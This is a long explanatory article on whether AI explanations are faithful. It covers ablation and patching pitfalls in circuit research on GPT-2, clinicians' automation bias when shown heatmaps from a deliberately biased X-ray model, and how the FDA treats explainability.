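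Other researchers have criticised how ROAR fills in removed pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies found pitfalls in using one fixed value. For example, a retrained network can learn to recognise a bird from the shape of the blank area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores are also biased towards blurry maps.

DeGrave and colleagues avoided most of these problems by swapping the markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. The altered images still looked like X-rays, and the model stayed the same. But they could run this test only because they already suspected the markers.

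### A circuit that picks the right name

Circuit researchers can leave the input unchanged, but they also have to choose what replaces the activations they remove. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They hypothesized that the model finds all the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains.

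They assigned these steps to 26 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others stop later heads from attending to it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept these heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences. Those sentences had three different names and so no right answer. This method, called mean ablation, removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar. They did not ablate the model's neuron layers. The model can't do the task with only the first of those layers, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

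They measured success by the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If $F$ is the average of this difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{F(\text{circuit})}{F(\text{model})} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

An average like this can hide errors. Here is an invented example with two prompts:

| | Whole model | Circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
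| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average difference | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |

The circuit is wrong on both prompts, but the errors cancel and it gets a perfect score. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 137.5%.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the name circuit has this problem in practice. The circuit's scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the percentages gave a much higher result than Wang and colleagues' method.

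The score also depended on the ablation method. It rose when Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads. The median was well above 100% when they cut connections only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which they consider the closest match to the original hypothesis. The score fell when they ignored those positions, and it tended to fall when they replaced activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method.

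Some of these differences arise because the ablations remove different information. Mean ablation preserves the information that the output should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it.

Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character. Because positions are the same in every input, patching in activations from another input does no harm, so the connection looks unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the position information, which makes the connection look essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of the true circuit in such models, but they recovered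 it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

So a score of 87% means little unless the researchers also say which ablation they used and why it suits their question.

### Components that take over

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they switched off all the name movers at once, but the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name instead. The team suspects this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

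This is a form of overdetermination, but some of the backup heads do little until the name movers are removed. A researcher who removed only the name movers could easily conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads $K$ from both the circuit and the whole model, and measured the gap

$$\big|F(\text{circuit without } K) - F(\text{model without } K)\big|$$

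The gap was small when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads or one whole type of head, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference, when they searched for the most damaging combinations. The ordinary faithfulness score did not reveal this. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, closer than the full circuit did.

### Comparison with random circuits

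A circuit's score is easier to interpret next to the scores of random circuits, which serve as null models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 random circuits of a given size to test whether a published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of all random circuits of that size. To conclude that it is at the usual 5% significance level, the published circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

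The name circuit and a GPT-2 circuit that completes a date range with a later year both passed, even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from much smaller transformers outperformed random circuits with 30% of the connections. These results are good evidence that researchers had found something real, but the test is easier than it sounds, because a random circuit that lacks one essential connection may do badly however many others it has.

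Shi and colleagues also set three stricter tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the whole model to outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the remaining model's performance to be unrelated to the whole model's. The minimality test checks for connections that the circuit doesn't need.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
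|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About 20% of the connections in the name circuit and half of those in the year circuit were unnecessary. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than the failures, because a circuit passes when the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

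They also found that the damage caused by knocking out a circuit is a poor guide to the circuit's quality. With one kind of patching, knocking out either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model, so judging by damage alone would mean concluding that each circuit matters more than the whole model.

### Patches that open a new route

Researchers can also patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can succeed for the wrong reason. They describe a network that copies its input $x$ to the output through three hidden units:

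$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit does all the work. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 moves the activations $h$ towards those of another run, $h'$, in that direction only:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

With $x = 1$ in the original run, $x = 5$ in the other run, and a direction that mixes the first two units equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the patched activations are $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5. Replacing the third unit's value with its value from the other run would give the same output. The patch takes the difference between the runs from a unit that the output ignores and writes it into a unit that is normally silent. A researcher who saw only the output would think that the first two units carry the signal.

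Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the name task. They trained one direction in a neuron layer that the name circuit does not use, and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each was trained to switch the information about which name came first. For the direction in the neuron layer, they also patched only the part that the layer's output weights pass on.

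| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neuron layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers either name. Patching the whole neuron layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but patching just one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. This difference would be odd if the model normally used this layer to carry the information. In the residual stream, both kinds of patch reversed the preference on average.

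Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such patches reveal facts about how networks spread information over many units. They point out that the readable-part test can reject a sound explanation. When they patched along only the readable part of the third unit's direction in the three-unit network, they got 1.8 instead of 5, although that unit carries the signal.

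This result depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, makes the output 5 for both the third unit and the misleading direction, so the test flags neither instead of both. Either way, Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't tell the two apart in this small network.

The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they flipped about 4% of answers by intervening on the neuron layer and 70% by intervening on the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything in the neuron layer, and Makelov and colleagues also think the model doesn't use that layer for this information. Comparing with the whole layer seems the most useful check, because it doesn't require agreement on what counts as an illusion.

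Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may work only for those two facts, so it needs testing on others.

### An algorithm that fits a random network

With a flexible enough method, researchers can make an intervention succeed in a network that has learned nothing. Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind matching an algorithm to a network by swapping activations between runs, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. Researchers may first pass the activations through a reversible function $\varphi$, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert back:

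$$h^{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h), \varphi(h'))\big)$$

Most studies restrict $\varphi$ to a rotation or something similarly simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

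They also tried this on networks that can't solve the task, using Pythia models with random weights on the name task. With a small neural network as $\varphi$, the match was perfect. The random model still carries information about which names occurred, as the random BERT did about the words in film reviews, and $\varphi$ can learn to do the comparison itself. During training, Pythia began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible $\varphi$ fitted nearly perfectly from the start. The score for a linear $\varphi$ rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

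That is a practical reason to prefer simple maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Models may also store some information in ways that a linear map would miss.

The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that $\varphi$ had not seen in training. New sentences with familiar names had not revealed this problem. Researchers who report a successful match should therefore say how different the test inputs were from the training inputs, and how well the same method does on a random network.

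### Predicting which features will steer a model

Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked them by intervening on the original model. When they swapped Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than flipping an answer with a trained direction, because the features were not trained to produce "Sacramento" and producing a particular new answer is harder than disrupting the old one. But the researchers chose which features to group and how strongly to steer them, and strong steering can push activations outside their normal range.

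Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. That rate measures how often a graph was informative, not how often an intervention would contradict a graph that looked convincing. We can't estimate the second rate from the published examples either, because the researchers chose to present cases that had worked.

Predicting an intervention's effect before trying it is a more direct test of understanding. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to green things. On the prompt "What is the color of grass?", suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's connections led mostly to features for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for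 blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the correct feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
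|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, ten groups is a very small sample, and the features were deliberately hard to tell apart. Still, the usual descriptions were little better than chance for predicting which feature mattered, so a researcher who labels a feature from its top passages should be cautious about assuming that it causes the behaviour the label suggests.

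### A language model with known parts

Researchers know the exact mechanisms of compiled transformers, but these models perform only toy tasks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to get closer to a real language model by training a five-layer model on short children's stories. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. The model's neurons scored 0.866 on automatic interpretability tests, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well.

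For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers set every neuron outside a circuit of 11 to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability. When they removed the 11 neurons instead, about 20% remained, so the other neurons could still produce part of it without the circuit. For 14 of 15 more prompts, they found circuits that kept at least 95% of the probability, typically with about 12 neurons.

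Because the model's real units are known, researchers can also check whether a dictionary method finds them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and gave both the correct number of features. They then compared what each real neuron adds to the output with the closest learned feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match.

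This somewhat supports using transcoders for attribution graphs. But the comparison favours them, because a transcoder has almost the same mathematical form as the layer it was imitating. Even with this advantage and the right number of features, the transcoder recovered the neurons only partly. Researchers also know the model's neurons in advance but not its circuits, so they still have to use ablation to find out which neurons produce "eat".

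### From tested inputs to new ones

A successful intervention shows that a component affects the output on the inputs researchers tried, with the replacement they chose for it. A heatmap alone doesn't show this. But the intervention still provides much less than a complete account of the model, which would also have to hold on other inputs.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their explanation of a GPT-2 circuit extended to new inputs. If GPT-2 finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. They wrote passages in which an extra sentence mentioned Mary again before John handed something over. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

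They had used the circuit to find a real weakness, although they admit that someone could have found it without the circuit. They also could not fully explain what happened inside the model on these passages. Some of the heads also attended to the second "Mary", and none of the sentences they had used to work out the circuit contained a second "Mary".

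## What heatmaps do to clinicians' judgement

A heatmap that faithfully reveals a model's error can prevent a misdiagnosis only if the clinician understands and acts on it. In a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians, some participants saw heatmaps showing that a model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray. They still made more mistakes than they had without any AI.

### A biased model with an obvious heatmap

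Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a likely cause.

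The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps, according to The Hospitalist. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI as a baseline, six with the predictions, and one last patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.

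A University of Michigan team trained one biased model to predict age, which it could do from signs such as low bone density, but told clinicians that it predicted pneumonia. The model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps, which highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine.

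AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of correct judgements:

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Baseline, no AI | 73% | 73% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Most of the fall came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11.3 points, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but the heatmaps did not protect clinicians from the biased model.

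Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen heatmaps they considered obvious, with all the highlighting on areas unrelated to the disease. The heatmaps showed what was wrong with the model, but the clinicians still relied on it.

The study doesn't establish why. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so some may have assumed that the model had found something meaningful in the bones. The participants were also not radiologists, and no real patient depended on their answers.

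Training might help clinicians spot faulty models. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists, advises asking whether a model relies on the right region or on something irrelevant, such as a label. Jabbour's participants could have rejected the biased model by asking this question. But in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, a warning about misleading cues didn't lower the ratings that heatmap users gave the faulty model.

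### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

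| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), experience made a bigger difference. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings, though the study had only nine readers.

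People can also recognise a finding correctly and still defer to the AI when deciding what to do. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that when residents classified a case correctly but the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they changed the patient's management to match the AI 19.4% of the time. Measuring only classification accuracy would have missed these errors.

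Clinicians who ignored AI altogether would avoid automation bias but lose the benefit of good advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, let $a$ be the share of advice that is right, $r$ the chance that a doctor follows right advice, and $w$ the chance that the doctor follows wrong advice. The doctor's accuracy is then

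$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive, so that it raises both $r$ and $w$ by the same amount $d$. Accuracy changes by

$$a\,d - (1-a)\,d = d\,(2a-1)$$

which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, the doctor's accuracy is 76%. A persuasive explanation that raises both rates by 10 points increases accuracy to 84%, although the doctor now catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

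### Experts, non-experts and always-correct advice

Some of the favourable results come from experiments in which the advice was always right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For half the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

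The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists and 3.4 points among radiologists, but only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that arrows help non-experts more, because the two gains are fairly similar, the main analysis did not test whether they differed, and the radiologists were already so accurate that they had little room to improve.

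The advice in Gaube and colleagues' study was always right, so a doctor's diagnosis counted as correct whenever it matched the advice. The study therefore can't distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree. The researchers wanted to test an ideal case in which advice is almost always right, and they call for research on explanations of wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same limitation.

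In another experiment from 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw global explanations, which compared the patient's X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease.

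| | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between physicians with and without boxes, but each physician saw only two such cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Physicians with boxes also aligned their diagnosis with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification.

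The type of explanation changed the physicians' decisions but had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change. Every physician received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

### Liking, trust, speed and accuracy

Evidence that clinicians like a tool's explanations, trust it more or finish sooner doesn't show that their diagnoses have improved, though a hospital might take it that way. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) measured trust and accuracy separately. In the study, 116 clinicians were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with an AI system's diagnoses, and finally with explanations as well. The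 explanations named features that dermatologists look for, such as white lines, and outlined them on the image.

The AI's diagnoses raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further gain. But the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. The clinicians also agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses more often, 67.9% of the time compared with 63% without explanations, although this change could have been due to chance.

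In the last phase, the AI told clinicians when it was unsure, but their average trust scores were almost identical for certain and uncertain predictions. When a clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher if the AI's explanation resembled the clinician's own. The correlation was only 0.087, but it suggests that a plausible explanation can increase trust without making the diagnosis better.

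In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons five ways of explaining a system that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. The saliency map had the lowest average satisfaction score (3.62), and a map of how certain the system was about each area had the highest (4.18). The surgeons did not rank the saliency map significantly above the plain outlines with no explanation.

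In a study by Khan and colleagues, some surgeons complained that a saliency map shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident. Others found that it emphasised obvious structures more than the boundaries where surgery is most dangerous. Their complaints seem reasonable, but the study used mock-ups on one still image and did not measure any surgical decisions. Surgeons' opinions of a display may not predict whether it helps them avoid mistakes or misleads them.

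Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They counted the studies that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
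| Finding it useful in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 |

The review has no separate category for speed, and its accuracy figure makes explanations look better than they are. One of the 23 positive results comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Nearly all the gain came from the predictions, and the heatmaps did not significantly improve accuracy. The evidence is also weak overall, because Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

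*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, covers medicine more broadly and reports less favourable results. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

Only six studies report safety results, but these results are the most relevant to catching a faulty model. In one study, clinicians followed 86% of the AI's answers even on cases where the answers were deliberately wrong. In another, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust.

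Clinicians may also ignore explanations. In the only real-time clinical deployment among the eight low-risk studies, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. Laboratory experiments can therefore overstate both the benefit and the harm of heatmaps, which affect diagnoses only if clinicians act on them.

### Explanations that helped

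Some explanations seem to improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI system's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The two positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review came from systems designed to counter automation bias. One deliberately made the advice harder to accept without thinking, and the other gave the doctor contrasting explanations to weigh. A heatmap attached to a single diagnosis may instead encourage automatic agreement.

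The order in which clinicians receive information may matter too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap and rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence. This suggests the heatmap alone led some participants away from a correct answer.

Written explanations have similar effects. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists received a language model's advice in different formats. They did best with step-by-step reasoning, which also led them to rely on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, though a familiar format for doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

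An explanation format that helps people detect one kind of error may still hide another. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists most trusted an explanation that followed their own clinical reasoning. A different format helped them check individual lesions but did not let them evaluate how the system had used those lesions to stage the cancer.

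### Who reads evidence from inside a language model

The people who read interpretability evidence about language models include the researchers who produce it, company staff who review a model before release, outside evaluators and government officials. The researchers can repeat an ablation or look at the features they left out of a diagram. Readers further from the work may have only a written summary and a few chosen examples.

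Clinicians like Jabbour's participants know that pneumonia is in the lungs, so a highlighted collarbone should look wrong to them. People reading an attribution graph usually can't check it this way, because they have no independent knowledge of how the model produces its answer.

In other respects, these readers may be better placed than clinicians. Finding faults is part of a reviewer's job, whereas a clinician is trying to diagnose a patient. Reviewers may also have days to examine the evidence, and they can ask for an ablation or a comparison with a random network.

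Two experiments offer indirect evidence of how well company reviewers, evaluators or officials would spot a false circuit, but neither gave them one and measured whether they noticed. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random directions as readily as in BERT's neurons, but they were only looking for patterns, not deciding whether to trust a claim about a model. In AuditBench, the investigator that overlooked useful internal evidence was an AI agent.

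### How to test those readers

Jabbour's experiment could be adapted fairly directly:

| | Jabbour and colleagues | A study of internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Hospital clinicians | Researchers, company reviewers, outside evaluators and officials |
| Cases | Patients with respiratory failure | Language models with and without a planted fault |
| Advice | A model's prediction | An auditor's conclusion about whether the fault is present |
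| Explanation | A heatmap | A circuit diagram or a set of labelled features |
| Misleading condition | A model that relies on age | A wrong conclusion supported by a false circuit |
| Main outcome | Correct diagnoses | Correct judgements about the model |

Readers would first judge some models from ordinary test results alone, to establish a baseline. They would then judge other models with an auditor's conclusion, which would be wrong for half of those models. A random half of the readers would also see the circuit or features that supposedly support the conclusion. The researchers would need explanations they knew were false. They could get these by swapping the feature labels, taking a circuit from a network with random weights, or using a circuit that had failed an ablation test.

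Researchers should report separately how often readers accept right and wrong conclusions. If circuit diagrams made readers accept both more often, the diagrams would be persuasive without being informative. Asking about satisfaction and trust would show whether readers who liked the diagrams were any better at spotting false ones. Researchers should also record how long each judgement took.

Such a study would need many readers. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong conclusions without a diagram, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% at the usual significance level. They would need about

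$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

judgements in each group. If each reader assessed three wrong conclusions, that would mean at least 128 readers per group, and probably more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Recruiting more than 250 people who review language models for a living could be difficult. A smaller study could still detect a large effect, or the researchers could recruit people with related technical experience.

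Another group could see the same diagrams along with the results of ablations and comparisons with random networks. If these readers rejected more false circuits without rejecting more true ones, developers would have good reason to include such results whenever they show a circuit to someone outside the research team.

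## What regulators ask of explanations

An explanation can make clinicians trust an AI system more without improving their diagnoses, so a regulator that accepted explanations as proof of safety could approve a faulty product. Medical regulators have mostly avoided this by asking manufacturers to show how often a product is right and treating explanations as information for users. New laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, don't require developers to explain what happens inside a model, and they set no standard for explanations that developers choose to give.

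### The FDA's principles and draft guidance

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning. According to MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), developers should consider whether people can interpret a model's outputs but focus on how well the clinician and the AI perform together. They should also run statistically sound tests under clinical conditions. Developers should tell users the basis for a decision "when available", so a product that offers no explanation can still comply.

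The three agencies kept this condition in 2024. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines "logic" as information about how a model reached its output, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The agencies consider this logic worth sharing when it is available and easy to understand. An unfaithful heatmap arguably doesn't count as logic, because it is not information about how the model reached its output. But the agencies suggest no way to tell a faithful heatmap from an unfaithful one.

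In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA accepts that explainability tools can make a model more transparent, but warns that poorly designed or untested ones "could also significantly mislead users". It therefore asks manufacturers to validate these tools for their intended users through "appropriate testing", but doesn't specify what testing is appropriate. A manufacturer might show that radiologists understand its heatmap without checking whether the heatmap changes when the model's weights change.

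The FDA is much more specific about performance. It asks manufacturers to fix the study protocol and statistical analysis in advance, keep the test data hidden from the developers, and report results with confidence intervals and for important groups of patients. Manufacturers should not adjust the model after seeing the test results. Circuit researchers who group features after seeing an attribution graph and publish the examples that worked would fall well short of this standard if it applied to them.

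The draft is less careful about trust. The FDA supports its case for transparency with findings that transparency can more than double people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards, which are short standard summaries, can increase users' trust. Neither finding shows that users make better decisions. But the FDA also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. Jabbour's experiment supports this warning, since clinicians followed the biased model even when they saw heatmaps centred on the wrong part of the X-ray.

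The guidance is not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

### Heatmaps as displays

The FDA's draft guidance mentions heatmaps as an example of a display that users can turn on or off. The agency asks manufacturers to describe how such settings might affect users' decisions and to explain any visualisations in the product's labelling. It also lists what a manufacturer should put in the public summary of an authorised product, including the type of model, its limitations, the data behind it and the statistical confidence of its predictions. The list doesn't include heatmaps or any evidence that they are faithful.

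US device regulations also treat a highlighted image as part of what a product does, rather than as evidence that it works. Radiology triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, by definition does not highlight a location in the original image, so adding a heatmap to the scan would make it a different type of device. Software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist is classified separately, and its manufacturer must show that radiologists perform better with it. If the marks are in the right places and help radiologists find disease, the manufacturer has evidence of benefit even if the marks don't show how the network reached its answer.

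### Software whose advice a clinician can check

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on how it explains its recommendations. Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's latest interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

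The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses a medical image. A heatmap, however faithful, can't take a pneumonia detector out of the FDA's jurisdiction. The FDA gives pairs of examples that show where it draws the line:

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate as a device | Similar software that it does |
|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis from clinical guidelines | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
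| Suggests a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment | Also analyses the patient's PET scans |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk over the next 24 hours |

The last pair differ in how much time the clinician has. The FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. It also cites automation bias, which it believes gets worse in urgent situations because people can't properly consider other information.

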